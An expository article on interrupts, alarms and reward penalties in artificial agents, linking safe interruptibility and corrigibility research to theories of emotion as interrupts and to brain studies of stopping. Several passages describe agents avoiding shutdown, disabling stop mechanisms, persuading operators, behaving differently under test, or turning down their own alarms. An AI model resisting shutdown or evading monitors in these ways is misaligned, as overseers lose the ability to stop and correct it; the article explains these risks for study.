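# Interrupts, Alarms and Reward Penalties in the Control of Artificial Agents

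## What are interrupts, alarms and reward penalties?

An artificial agent is a program or machine that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Its designers can try to keep it from doing harm by building in a mechanism that stops and redirects it when something goes wrong, or by lowering the score it maximises when it does harm.

Suppose a warehouse robot is carrying a box down an aisle when a person steps into its path. One version, the braking robot, has a detector for people at close range. When the detector fires, the wheels lock, no matter what the robot is doing or how late the box is. Another version, the points robot, has no such device. Its designers award it points for delivering boxes and take points away for collisions, and it works out from its camera images what to do about the person. It might brake, swerve or carry on a little more slowly.

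### The braking robot

An agent's *control architecture* is the arrangement of its parts that determines what it attends to and does next. The braking robot has a route planner, a camera, a gripper, motors, and a line from the detector to the motors that the planner cannot block. In *Damasio, Descartes, Alarms and Meta-management*, the computer scientist Aaron Sloman (1998) used the phrase for agents that have many changing motives and live in a world they can only partly predict. Sloman (2004) says in *What Are Emotion Theories About?* that specifying an architecture requires listing the kinds of component, the connections between them, the forms in which they represent information, and what each of them is for. Two robots with identical parts can therefore have different architectures if the detector is connected to the planner in one and directly to the motors in the other.

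An *interrupt* is a signal that suspends the current activity and passes control to another routine. The term comes from computing, where one process sends such a signal to another. The book chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts* gives the example of a person or robot who is walking home and planning dinner when a car speeds toward them. They must detect that something is wrong, even before identifying what, and the signal must reach the whole system so that both the walking and the planning stop. An agent does better by committing to one plan than by jumping between several, but it then needs a way to break that commitment. The chapter follows Herbert Simon's theory from the 1960s, in which emotions serve this function in people.

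An *alarm* is a fast detector that runs alongside the main activity and can trigger an interrupt across the whole system. Sloman describes a mechanism that reacts to patterns, takes inputs from many components and sends outputs to many others, so that it can reorganise everything very quickly. He calls the process that interrupts another "fast and therefore relatively stupid". The braking robot, for example, may well lock its wheels in response to something harmless, such as a coat on a hook.

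An interrupt does not need an alarm, because a supervisor with a remote control can detect the problem instead. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong allow an interrupt to be triggered either by automatic recognition that a robot is about to go over a cliff or by a special signal from a human operator.

An agent's *response routine* is what it does once interrupted, such as freezing, fleeing, replanning or halting. Orseau and Armstrong call this the interruption policy, and their examples are stepping away from the cliff and stopping all motion at once. It helps to consider the routine separately from the alarm, because either can be bad while the other is good. For example, a robot may spot every person but respond by cutting its motors halfway up a ramp, so that it rolls back down with its box. Designers usually prepare these routines in advance, because an emergency leaves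 too little time to work out a plan. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* adds that self-preservation is hard to learn by trial and error, since by the time an agent discovers that a situation is lethal, it is too late to avoid it.

### The points robot

The points robot comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A *state* is the agent's information about its situation at a given moment, such as where the robot is, what it is carrying and whether someone is standing in the aisle. An *action* is anything the agent can choose to do in that state, such as moving one metre forward or waiting. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a single number. Suppose the designers set the reward at −1 for every move, to encourage speed, +50 for a delivery and −100 for a collision. The −100 is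 a *reward penalty*, a negative amount added to the reward when something unwanted happens.

The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of future rewards. If the shelf is five moves away and nothing goes wrong, the return is 50 − 5 = 45. If the robot first waits three moves for the person to pass, it is 42. Usually later rewards count for less, and the return becomes

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

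where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and the discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the fifty points that arrive on the fifth move are worth about 33 now.

A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each situation. A *value* is the expected return from a state, or from an action taken in that state, if the agent follows a given policy from then on. Reward and value can differ. The robot loses one point for turning into a crowded aisle, the same as for any other move, but the turn may have a low value because people often step out further along. Because the agent chooses actions by their values, whether it waits for the person or drives on depends on the size of the penalty and how likely a collision is.

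The points robot therefore has no separate mechanism for stopping it. It stops only when stopping has the highest value in its current state, and the penalty covers only what somebody thought to penalise. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, by the DeepMind researchers Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), separates the reward function, which the agent receives, from a performance function, which the agent never sees and which represents what the designers want. A penalty for collisions brings the two functions closer on collisions, but a robot that misses people by a centimetre at full speed still loses no points.

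Learning methods differ in which behaviour they evaluate. Suppose the robot makes one move in ten at random while it learns, to explore, and the shortest route runs along the edge of a loading dock. *On-policy* learning evaluates the behaviour the robot actually follows, including the random moves, so occasional falls off the dock lower the short route's value and the robot takes a longer one. *Off-policy* learning evaluates a different policy, usually the best one. That policy makes no random moves, so the short route keeps its high value, and the robot keeps driving along the edge and occasionally falls off. The standard textbook examples are Sarsa for on-policy learning and Q-learning for off-policy learning.

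### Where each signal enters

An interrupt overrides the policy's choice of action while the response routine runs, and by itself changes nothing else. For example, a robot that brakes for a person sets off again once the person has gone, and will come down the same aisle just as fast the next day.

A penalty changes which actions an agent prefers, through either learning or planning. If the agent learns purely by trial and error, it receives the −100 penalty for hitting a person only after a collision, so the penalty can't prevent the first one. The penalty then lowers the value the agent assigns to the actions that led to the collision, which makes it less likely to repeat them. An agent that plans with a model of its surroundings can take the penalty into account beforehand, if its model predicts the collision. In both cases the agent still chooses its own actions, and other rewards can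 outweigh the penalty.

Designers can combine interrupts and penalties, and for a real warehouse they probably should. The brake would stop the robot when a person is already in the way, and the points would teach it to prefer aisles where people seldom walk. Designers can also deduct points whenever the brake fires. Physical pain seems to work like this. *Emotions and desires as interrupts* treats pain as the most basic interrupt, which suppresses whatever the organism was doing and triggers an urgent response, such as pulling a hand away from the stove. The same pain also acts as a penalty by making the person less inclined to touch the stove again.

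An interrupt can also act as a penalty without anyone intending it. The points robot loses a point per move, so if a brake holds it still for ten moves, it loses ten points, though nobody meant the halt as a punishment. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a larger reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it has more reason to stay indoors and sort, although the humans only meant to keep it dry and still consider the outdoor job more important.

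The effect of a halt on what the robot learns depends largely on how the designers represent it. If the robot's learning treats the halt as a fact about the world ("outside, I get stuck"), the halt becomes part of the task and affects the values the robot learns. Orseau and Armstrong propose treating it instead as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, rather like the random moves beside the loading dock, which off-policy learning can disregard. Their goal, which they call *safe interruptibility*, is that interruptions should not teach a learner to avoid or seek them.

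### Corrigibility, shutdown and predictability

A robot that tries to avoid its own brake poses a different problem from a robot with a poor brake. Comparing the designs requires checking more than whether the robot delivers the box without hurting the person.

*Corrigibility* is an agent's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its operators without resisting or manipulating them. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, sets four requirements for such an agent. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report the fault. It should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents. A robot that detects a dead battery in the supervisor's remote control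 but does not report it fails the third requirement, even though it has never disobeyed a command.

Definitions of corrigibility differ in how much active help they require from the agent. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes an agent that recognises it is flawed or unfinished and helps its operators maintain, improve or replace it. The Alignment Forum's entry *Corrigibility* requires only non-interference in its main definition and reserves assistance for a stronger one, because people might prefer an AI to stay passive about its own shutdown. Non-interference is enough for comparing interrupts and penalties.

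Researchers also apply the word "corrigible" to different things. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) apply it to conduct, meaning that the agent follows a human overseer's instructions without influencing the overseer inappropriately. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) applies it to goals that give an agent no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper updates to the goal. "Proper" excludes updates from unauthorised people, such as a passer-by trying to reprogram a warehouse robot, and a later version of the paper refers to changes requested through designated channels. The braking robot could do rather well on obedience and still fail Hudson's test, because the brake works whatever the robot's goal gives it an incentive to do.

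A robot is stoppable if pressing its stop button stops it. It does not resist if it does nothing to keep the button from being pressed or from working. A robot can have one of these properties without the other. One that has learned to work in the corner where the remote control gets no signal is resisting, though it can still be stopped everywhere else. One with a broken button may have no tendency to resist. Soares and colleagues point out that stoppability is straightforward to program in simple agents. Problems arise when an agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking access to the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a new agent that has no button. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", since a sufficiently clever one might find a way around restraints that looked solid to the people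 who built them.

*Behaviour around shutdown* is narrower and easier to state. Thornley, a philosopher at Oxford, requires that an agent shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. The agent must not try to cause the pressing because a robot that earned more points for being switched off than for delivering boxes would have a reason to knock over shelves until somebody switched it off. The competence requirement rules out a robot that never moves. Soares and colleagues add that any agents the machine builds must obey shutdown commands too. They concede that defining a safe shutdown is itself a hard problem, as the example of the robot on the ramp suggests.

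*Predictability* is how well an operator can say in advance what the agent will do, including in unfamiliar situations, which test it most. A warehouse manager can watch the robot meet adults on foot for a month and still be unsure how it will react to a child on a scooter. Leike and colleagues study a closely related problem called distributional shift, in which an agent has to behave robustly in surroundings that differ from those it trained in. Robust behaviour is not quite the same as predictable behaviour, however. A robot that freezes at every reflection in the floor is easy to predict but useless, while one that finds a new way round each obstacle may perform well and still surprise its manager every time.

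Past behaviour can also mislead. Leike and colleagues warn that a capable agent might pass its tests and then act differently in deployment, much as some diesel cars ran differently when they detected an emissions test. For the braking robot, the manager needs to find out whether a child on a scooter sets off the detector, and whether locking the wheels is the right response at that spot. For the points robot, the manager needs to know which action has the highest learned value in a state the robot has never been in.

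## Why did emotions come to be described as interrupts?

The description of emotions as interrupts came out of an argument about whether computer programs could explain human thought. By the early 1960s psychologists had written programs that searched for proofs and played chess, and offered them as theories of how people solve problems. The psychologist Ulric Neisser objected in 1963 that human thinking begins in close association with feelings and almost always serves several motives at once. The programs had no feelings, and most pursued a single goal. Herbert Simon, who wrote such programs at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, thought Neisser was largely right about them. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, tried to work out what a program would need to meet the objection.

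### A mind that does one thing at a time

Simon assumed that the brain works serially, meaning that it does only a few things at once. To make this precise, he defined "at once" as within a tenth of a second, about as long as the simplest reflex takes, and a "thing" as a *chunk*, a single familiar item such as a digit or a short word. On this account, the brain works on about seven of the chunks in its memory within a tenth of a second.

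One reason to believe that the brain works serially is that people can attend to very little at a time. Simon also argued that a brain doing many things at once would be hard to keep in order. If two parts run side by side and each uses what the other has stored, each needs information about how recently the other updated its store. The more often they interact, the more exact the timing must be, and the mechanism that coordinates it must work serially. For example, patting your head while rubbing your stomach takes some supervision of the two movements.

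He also assumed that a hierarchy of goals directs behaviour. His example is a program for walking to the 1400 block of a street, which consists of walking a block, crossing the intersection, checking the number and repeating if necessary. Walking a block is itself a smaller program of steps with the left foot and the right. Every step serves the goal at the top, so the system is rather single-minded.

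Each goal also needs a rule for when to stop pursuing it, and Simon gave four. The agent can stop because it has achieved the goal, as when a chess program finds checkmate. It can stop because the result is good enough, which Simon called *satisficing*, as when the program settles for any move that wins at least a pawn. It can stop out of impatience, when a set amount of time has run out, perhaps with the best option so far. It can also stop out of discouragement, when it has tried a certain set of methods and all have failed.

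Because goals end, an animal can pursue them one at a time. If it gets hungry while building a nest, it can finish the nest and then look for food. This *queuing* works if the animal's needs together take up only a small part of its time and if each need arises early enough. Hunger, for example, has to start long enough before starvation for the animal to find a meal. A single goal can also include several requirements. Simon's gentleman wants to satisfy his hunger by eating roast beef that he has paid for, using a knife and fork and wearing a dinner jacket. With these two mechanisms, a serial system can serve many motives without emotion.

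### Why queuing fails

Queuing fails when a need has a deadline. Someone planning dinner on the walk home must react to an oncoming car immediately. Simon concluded that an agent with such needs must have a process that runs continuously, or almost continuously, to notice when the current activity has to stop. That process must also be able to interrupt the activity, which the agent may then resume or abandon. A serial brain can do this by switching quickly between the task and the monitoring. EPAM, a program of the time that simulated people learning syllables from a rotating drum, already worked this way. When the drum turned, the program interrupted its learning to attend to the new syllable.

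Simon thought that urgent needs in people come from three sources. Some come from unpredictable events, such as a loud noise that warns of danger. Others come from the body, usually when it runs short of something. The rest come from memory, since a thought can interrupt a person as forcefully as a noise, as happens in anxiety.

He described hunger and thirst slightly differently. Each drive grows stronger with the hours since the animal last ate or drank, and generally grows faster for whatever the body stores less of. When a drive passes its threshold, it interrupts what the animal is doing instead of being dealt with in turn. As an invented example, if thirst rises by four points an hour and hunger by one, and both thresholds are 24, thirst will interrupt the animal after six hours without water, and hunger after a day without food.

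This would all apply to any machine with deadlines. Simon connected it to emotion by looking at what sudden, intense stimuli do to people. They disrupt the brain's electrical rhythms, which he took as a sign that new goals were replacing old ones. They also arouse the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate and other automatic functions. People report feelings as well. Simon thought the change of goals came before the bodily arousal, because animals still show normal emotional behaviour after experimenters destroy many of the connections between the brain and the autonomic system. He assumed that the feelings came last. He largely left the arousal and the feelings aside, so his claim that emotion is an interruption mechanism is mainly about how emotion affects behaviour.

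Describing emotions as interrupts also meant claiming that they are useful. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft drops what he is doing and carries out a long, organised sequence of actions. But if the stimulus persists, it keeps interrupting the response too, and a person never completes a sensible reaction to the danger.

### How experience changes interruptions

Through learning, stimuli can gain or lose the power to interrupt, and responses to them change, usually for the better. An unskilled cyclist who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to look at the road. With practice, the cyclist acquires a different program, roughly "carry on the conversation while keeping your balance", and rarely has to stop talking. Practice also removes the beginner's tendency to overcorrect, which causes further interruptions. Simon expected emotion to fade along with the interruptions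 and to appear mostly in unfamiliar situations that demand a quick response. Learning can also make responses worse. Someone who fails to respond in time and gets hurt may react more hastily and less sensibly next time.

The theory is less definite about dealings with other people, who are the most unpredictable part of most people's surroundings. As children grow, they learn to recognise more signs in other people's behaviour that call for attention, which should make social life more emotional, but they also learn to anticipate what others will do, which should make it less so. Simon admitted that he could not predict from his theory which effect would be stronger, and could only report the common observation that emotion in company seems to increase through adolescence and then slowly decline.

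Simon made a clearer prediction about rats. A hungry rat in a maze can learn where it will get a shock, although this has nothing to do with finding food, because the shock interrupts its search and redirects its attention. Simon predicted that a hungrier rat would be less sensitive to interruption and so learn less from the shock. His interrupts are therefore weaker than the warehouse robot's brake, because a creature that wants something badly enough may carry on despite them.

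Simon thought this kind of learning does not depend on whether the interrupting event also punishes the rat. He held that an animal learns about whatever it attends to, provided it can see the results, and that its active goals determine what it attends to. Reward and punishment matter because they "install and replace goal systems". On this view, punishment acts more like a switch between programs than like a reward penalty.

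### From one interrupt to several emotions

Simon's theory explains why an agent should sometimes drop its plan, but it explains little about why fear differs from anger. In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions*, Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) tried to explain the difference by describing the mind as a collection of partly independent processors that exchange two kinds of signal. Most signals have content, such as an instruction or a description of the world. Emotion signals have no content and spread through the whole system, rather as hormones do, putting it into one of a few modes.

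If you are watching television alone at home and hear a door open, fright interrupts your viewing, prepares you to escape, and leaves you wary for a while. Oatley and Johnson-Laird proposed that there are at least five such emotional modes, each of which begins at a typical turning point in a plan and moves the person on to something else.

| Emotion | What has happened to the plan | What the person does next |
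|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Its smaller goals are being met | Continues, with changes where needed |
| Sadness | It has failed badly, or its goal is lost | Does nothing, or looks for a new plan |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stops, watches closely or escapes |
| Anger | Something blocks it | Tries harder, or attacks |
| Disgust | Something is unfit to eat | Rejects it, or withdraws |

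Each mode leaves the person a small choice of actions. A frightened mammal can at least choose between freezing and running, though evolution has also supplied some default responses, such as freezing. Oatley and Johnson-Laird contrasted this with an insect or a car-assembly robot, which responds to each cue with one fixed action and would fail disastrously in surroundings it did not suit.

In Oatley and Johnson-Laird's theory, emotions follow changes in how well a plan seems to be going, and only some of those changes interrupt the plan. Happiness fits the word "interrupt" badly, since a happy person continues with what they are doing. Oatley and Johnson-Laird used computer programmers as an example. An experienced programmer who finds a bug usually knows what kind of repair it needs, so the problem stays small and the work remains absorbing. A novice may not know what input the machine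 needs, or whether the next keystroke will make things worse. The same bug then puts the novice's whole plan in doubt, and the novice becomes anxious or angry.

They also objected that emotions outlast interruptions. A fright is over in a moment, but the mood it leaves can last for hours. They therefore proposed that emotion also keeps the new priority in place until the person has dealt with it or given up. This seems an improvement on Simon's theory, because an agent that stopped for every danger and then forgot about it would not survive long.

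*Emotions and desires as interrupts* extends the theory to pain and desire, which psychologists usually don't count as emotions. Disgust interrupts slightly earlier than pain, for example when food smells rotten, and fear can interrupt while the danger is still distant. The chapter distinguishes fear from merely detecting a threat. A pedestrian may notice a car and go on thinking about dinner, and becomes afraid only if a further judgement of importance and urgency triggers the interrupt.

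The chapter treats strong desire similarly. A shopper sees a favourite brand of chocolate, forgets the shopping list and begins planning how to get the chocolate. In psychology, the *elaborated intrusion* theory of desire describes this as an intruding thought that the person then elaborates on. The chapter suggests that a fast neural network estimates the value of having the chocolate, and that this estimate sets off the interrupt. Habits don't usually interrupt people this way. For example, people who hum while walking rarely stop what they are doing because they feel an urge to hum.

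Including pain and desire makes the theory more general, but it also makes interruption a poor definition of emotion. Oatley and Johnson-Laird say that pain and hunger are not emotions in themselves, yet both interrupt. EPAM also broke off its learning whenever the drum turned, though nobody would say it felt anything.

### Evidence from the brain

Researchers have looked for the interrupt mainly by studying how people stop a movement they have already begun. In the *stop-signal task*, volunteers respond as quickly as possible to one signal, but on some trials a second signal follows and they must try to hold back. Wessel, Jenkinson and colleagues (2016), in *Surprise disrupts cognition via a fronto-basal ganglia suppressive mechanism*, gave the stop signal on a third of trials and kept adjusting its delay so that people stopped about half the time. An ordinary response took 485 milliseconds,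 and stopping took about 237.

They wanted to know whether surprise interrupts thinking through the same mechanism. Volunteers memorised a string of consonants, waited, heard a sound and then answered a question about the letters. The sound was usually a plain tone, but on one trial in five it was birdsong. Among twenty volunteers, accuracy was 77.9% after the tone and 71.4% after birdsong. In a second group of twenty, the figures were 80% and 75.4%. Birdsong reduced accuracy more when it was more surprising.

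The second group also did the stop-signal task while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. For each person, Wessel and colleagues identified the component of the recording that marked successful stopping. The same component became more active after birdsong, and its activity helped explain the memory failures. The researchers also recorded from seven people with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in the *subthalamic nucleus*, a small structure deep in the brain that earlier studies had linked to stopping. Its activity rose after birdsong, and rose most when a strong surprise led to a memory error.

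These are correlations in small groups, but experiments on mice have tested for causation. Fife, Gutierrez-Reed and colleagues (2017), in *Causal role for the subthalamic nucleus in interrupting behavior*, used light to switch neurons in the nucleus on or off while mice licked strawberry milk. Switching the neurons on with a single 50-millisecond flash after the second lick made the mice more likely to stop right then. Silencing the neurons made a sudden light and noise less disruptive. In a pilot with three mice, the light and noise lost some of their effect over several days, as Simon would have expected.

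The mice did not seem to find the flashes unpleasant, since those whose neurons responded to the light began at least as many bouts of licking as the control mice. An interrupt can apparently stop an animal's behaviour without punishing it, which supports treating interrupts and penalties as separate mechanisms. Fife and colleagues allow that the flash might have triggered another movement that interfered with licking.

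*Activation of Subthalamic Nucleus Stop Circuit Disrupts Cognitive Performance* describes a similar memory impairment in mice. They had to remember a location during a delay. When an unfamiliar cue ended the delay, they responded more slowly, made more errors and earned fewer rewards.

The halt appears to be fairly indiscriminate. According to *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, suppressing the whole motor system is enough to end a movement in people, without a later step that cancels the particular command. *Cortico-basal ganglia dynamics of global and selective response inhibition in humans* compares brain activity after signals to stop altogether, signals to stop only one response and signals that people were told to ignore. The activity was similar at first in all three cases and differed only later. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately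 for different sensory modalities* adds that the brain tracks surprises in each sense separately, although they seem to engage a common mechanism for holding back movement. Having many detectors trigger one general stopping mechanism would be a sensible design for an interrupt.

In *The Subthalamic Nucleus Controls Action Timing under Threat*, Zhou, Sajid and colleagues (2026) trained mice to move to another compartment within seven seconds of a tone to avoid a shock. On some trials, a different tone sounded after the mouse had set off, and the mouse then had to stop. Exciting the subthalamic nucleus made the mice set off sooner, and high-frequency stimulation left them unable to wait or stop. The nucleus therefore can't be simply a brake. A defender of the interrupt theory could reply that fear should start an escape as readily as it interrupts eating, but that would not explain why the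 mice lost their ability to stop.

In 2006 Dayan and Yu proposed that short bursts of norepinephrine, a brain chemical also called noradrenaline, serve as an interrupt signal. In their theory, the brain predicts what will happen next and tolerates some ordinary variation, such as a bus coming two minutes late. If the bus turns down the wrong street, that suggests the prediction itself was wrong, and a burst prompts the rest of the brain to revise its model. *Phasic norepinephrine is a neural interrupt signal for unexpected events* (2019) tests this by measuring people's pupils while they listen to rapid sequences of tones, some of which abruptly break a pattern while others settle into one. As its title indicates, it supports the proposal. MIT News describes a study in mice in which noradrenaline also helped the brain learn from surprising outcomes, so the signal may do more than interrupt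 current activity.

Most of these experiments used surprise, however, and a snatch of birdsong is unlikely to frighten anyone. Oatley and Johnson-Laird did not count surprise as a basic emotion, because they thought it could accompany many emotions and mark an abrupt change from one mode to another. The experiments are good evidence that brains contain something like an interrupt, but weaker evidence that fear or anger consists of one.

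### Rival accounts of what emotion does

The psychologist Nico Frijda held that an emotion is essentially a state of *action readiness*, in which the body prepares to move in a certain way. This explains why an angry person clenches their fists before acting. But readiness may not set emotion apart, since a simple learning network that turns a stimulus into a movement also prepares an action. The interrupt theory at least gives fear a distinguishing feature, which is that it can interrupt a plan already under way.

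In *What are Emotional States and Their Functions?*, Rolls (2018) defines emotions as states produced by rewards and punishers. A reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will escape or avoid. The emotion depends partly on whether the reward or punisher arrives, fails to arrive or stops. For example, a bus rushing towards someone produces fear, and the end of pain produces relief. When an expected reward fails to arrive, a person may become angry if they can do something about it and sad if they can't.

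Rolls argues that the main advantage of emotion is flexibility. Genes specify what is rewarding or punishing, and the animal can then learn any action that gets the reward or avoids the punisher. This covers relief, grief and joy far better than Simon's theory does. But Rolls's list of nine functions of emotion does not include stopping what the animal is already doing. His account explains why people want to avoid the bus, but not how the danger interrupts someone absorbed in planning dinner. The two theories are largely compatible, because a punisher could both interrupt an animal and give it a new goal.

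Shenhav disagrees with the interrupt theory more deeply in *The affective gradient hypothesis*. He argues that feelings are the only kind of value behind motivated behaviour, whether impulsive or deliberate. By *affect* he means a quality, such as good or bad, that belongs to everything a person perceives, remembers or imagines, even if it is as mild as being fairly pleased with lunch. Someone writing a grant application may at once feel hope of winning the money, dread of missing the deadline and growing hunger. The more vivid the prospect, the more strongly the feeling influences what the person does. In Shenhav's view, goals need no separate place in the mind, because "pursuing a goal" just describes the result of these influences.

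On this theory, a person who breaks off to eat needs no special signal, because the prospect of food has become more attractive than carrying on. *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026) reports a talk in which Shenhav explained that he wants a single system of value because two systems would need something to decide between them, and how it decides would also need explaining. A hard-wired interrupt avoids this problem because it is built to take priority. Simon's theory only partly avoids it, because his hungrier rat resists interruption, so something must still decide between the hunger and the shock.

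The talk also covered why people are so rarely distracted. Someone listening to a lecture doesn't normally think of walking out. If their phone buzzes and they do think of it, they feel at once how awful leaving would be, and they stay. Shenhav's group calls such prospects *affective cliffs*. In the discussion, Rosa Cao asked whether this was just reinforcement learning with affect as the reward. Shenhav agreed in part, but said his theory needs only a few outcomes the person has in mind at the moment, whereas standard reinforcement learning needs the values of actions worked out in advance.

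### Emotions that interrupt nothing

Oatley and Johnson-Laird tell the story of Xavier, who promises to feed a friend's cat while she is away and forgets. When he suddenly remembers, his heart pounds, he drops his work and he rushes to her house. The interrupt theory describes this moment well. But the cat has gone, and Xavier then feels remorse, which depends on how he expects his friend to see him and on whether he can still think of himself as trustworthy. The theory explains little about this remorse, or about how one person's anxiety spreads to others.

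In a footnote, Simon mentioned a case that his theory probably did not cover, the intense emotion that people sometimes feel when listening to music. The listener's body is aroused, as in fear, but not by an interruption, since the listener may have been doing nothing except listening and continues to listen. He added that "emotion" is an everyday word for a mixture of phenomena, which may have different mechanisms. The interrupt theory therefore works best for fright and other emotions that make people stop what they are doing, and there is no good reason to extend it to the rest.

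## How is an alarm built into an agent's architecture?

Simon argued that an agent with deadlines must watch for urgent needs and be able to drop what it is doing. He said less about which needs should interrupt it when several arise at once. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, approached the problem through motives, meaning the wishes, worries and goals that lead an agent to act. New motives can arise at any moment, and a real or imagined setback to one motive can disturb what the agent is doing to satisfy another. In Sloman's later summary of the argument, a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world needs mechanisms that let one process interrupt or modify another, and any robot with such mechanisms can get into emotional states.

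In *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, Beaudoin and Sloman (1991) described how people have many motives that don't derive from a single higher goal and can't plan for all of them together. People must be open to interruption, but they can't function under continual interruption.

### Which motives get through?

Beaudoin and Sloman place a filter between new motives and the part of the agent that thinks about them. Each motive has an *insistence*, a quick estimate of its importance and urgency, and it gets the agent's attention only if its insistence exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises when the agent is busy with something important and urgent, so that lesser motives don't distract it.

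A goal can be important in itself or because it leads to something else that matters. In the second case, its importance also depends on the alternatives, so catching a particular bus matters less if another bus would do. Urgency concerns the consequences of delay. At a quarter to five, someone who wants the five o'clock train has fifteen minutes before it is too late. The consequences can also build gradually, as when a student loses five points for each day an essay is late. Urgency doesn't always increase with time. A gardener who misses the season for planting seeds may as well wait for the next one.

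Beaudoin and Sloman planned to test their ideas on a robot nursemaid. It sits outside a nursery of robot babies, which can fall into ditches, run out of battery, become ill or start hitting one another when an area gets crowded. Simpler robots called nannies carry out the nursemaid's instructions and report problems to it, but it can't deal with every report.

Suppose insistence runs from 0 to 10 (the numbers here are invented). The nursemaid is planning how to get an injured baby to the infirmary, and the nursemaid's threshold is 6. A nanny reports that another baby's battery is half empty. A quick rule based only on the remaining charge gives the motive to recharge this baby an insistence of 3, so the nursemaid carries on planning. If it had been idle, with a threshold of 2, it would have considered the battery straight away. Then a nanny reports a baby moving about close to a ditch. A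 rule based on distance and movement gives the motive to protect this baby an insistence of 9, so the nursemaid interrupts its planning to consider the danger.

The nursemaid can now use slower methods to estimate how soon the baby will reach the edge, how much a rescue matters compared with its other goals, and how much effort the rescue would take. If a nanny is already standing beside the baby, the rescue takes little effort, so the nursemaid tells the nanny to pick the baby up and then returns to the infirmary problem. It may have to change its plan if it was counting on the same nanny, or abandon the plan if the injured baby has died in the meantime.

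The filter can make mistakes in both directions. The baby near the ditch may have been moving safely alongside it. The baby with the half-empty battery may be so far from the recharge point that its motive should have been rated much higher than 3. The nursemaid could avoid such mistakes by working out every baby's route before deciding whether to pay attention, but working out the routes would itself take attention. The estimate has to use little computation to protect the agent's thinking, so it will sometimes be wrong.

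Insistence is a single measure, but Beaudoin and Sloman doubted that the fuller assessment could be reduced to one. One goal may serve a person's health and another their friendships, with no common scale for comparing them. A committee member who refuses to tolerate unjustified discrimination can oppose any proposal that breaks that rule without giving the rule an enormous numerical weight. The points robot in the warehouse cannot do this, because its reward puts collisions and late boxes on the same scale.

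### An alarm that reaches every layer

Sloman's alarm can redirect the whole agent, whereas a filter controls what reaches the agent's deliberation. The alarm belongs to a family of designs called CogAff, named after the Cognition and Affect project at the University of Birmingham. These designs divide an agent's mechanisms into perception, central processing and action, and divide each of those into three layers.

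The *reactive* layer responds directly to what it detects, as when a person blinks at a puff of air. The *deliberative* layer builds multi-step plans and compares them. Sloman doesn't count a neural network as deliberative if it merely selects the strongest of several possible responses. The third layer, *meta-management*, monitors and controls the agent's thinking, for example by noticing that it has been stuck on the same problem for an hour. All three layers run at the same time, so the agent doesn't have to finish perceiving before it thinks, or finish thinking before it acts.

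Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, gave an engineering reason for separating control in this way. A single controller that handled every circumstance would be very complicated. Dividing it into modules for different circumstances helps, but each module would then have to keep checking whether it should still be running and, if not, which module should replace it. It is simpler to have another mechanism monitor the situation and switch between modules.

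The alarm is a special case of this. It can monitor the agent's own processes as well as its surroundings. It can make the agent freeze or flee, and Sloman also mentions slowing down, changing direction and examining the options more thoroughly. If a shelf started to fall in the warehouse, for example, an alarm could lock a robot's wheels, suspend its route planning and turn its cameras towards the noise before the robot had identified the shelf.

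The alarm must respond too quickly to check whether the noise came from a shelf or a radio, so it will sometimes miss a real emergency and sometimes react to a harmless noise. Training can reduce both kinds of error, and Sloman thinks alarms should be trainable anyway, because neither evolution nor a designer can foresee every change in the agent's surroundings.

Meta-management can also control when the alarm may interrupt, for example by raising the threshold of the attention filter. Sloman distinguishes learning not to react to certain things from learning to limit the harm a reaction does. A driver who has learned the second may still be startled by a wasp in the car, but keeps hold of the wheel.

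This is sensible for an animal but riskier in a safety device. If a robot can turn down its own alarm, then whatever drives the robot to finish its deliveries could also make it turn the alarm down too far. The braking robot avoids this problem because its planner can't block the line from the detector to the motors.

Somebody may also tamper with the monitor. Sloman describes a system for protecting software from intruders, which Catriona Kennedy designed in her doctoral research. Several monitors watch the main program and one another. After training, each can detect unusual behaviour in the program or in any monitor, including itself, and repair the fault by restoring the original code. An intruder would have to disable all the monitors at once to escape detection. Sloman doesn't claim that animals work this way, but the arrangement gives artificial agents some protection against the failure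 of an alarm, which a single alarm can't signal about itself.

### When the agent cannot keep its attention where it wants it

A filter that can let motives through against the agent's wishes also explains how an agent can partly lose control of its attention, which Sloman calls a *perturbance*. Someone in grief may decide to spend the morning on a tax return but keep thinking about the dead person. Their meta-management has chosen the tax return, but the thoughts are insistent enough to get past the filter.

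Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, linked types of emotion to different layers. *Primary emotions*, such as being startled, depend on old reactive mechanisms that people share with many other animals. *Secondary emotions*, such as apprehension about a risky plan, also require deliberation, because the agent has to imagine what might go wrong. *Tertiary emotions*, such as infatuation or humiliation, involve meta-management and include perturbances.

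Sloman's account partly answers Oatley and Johnson-Laird's objection that emotions outlast interruptions. He treats grief and jealousy as dispositions that can lie dormant for long periods, then surface when a reminder sets them off or other demands on attention subside. A person may therefore grieve throughout a busy day at work without the grief interrupting them, then break down in the evening.

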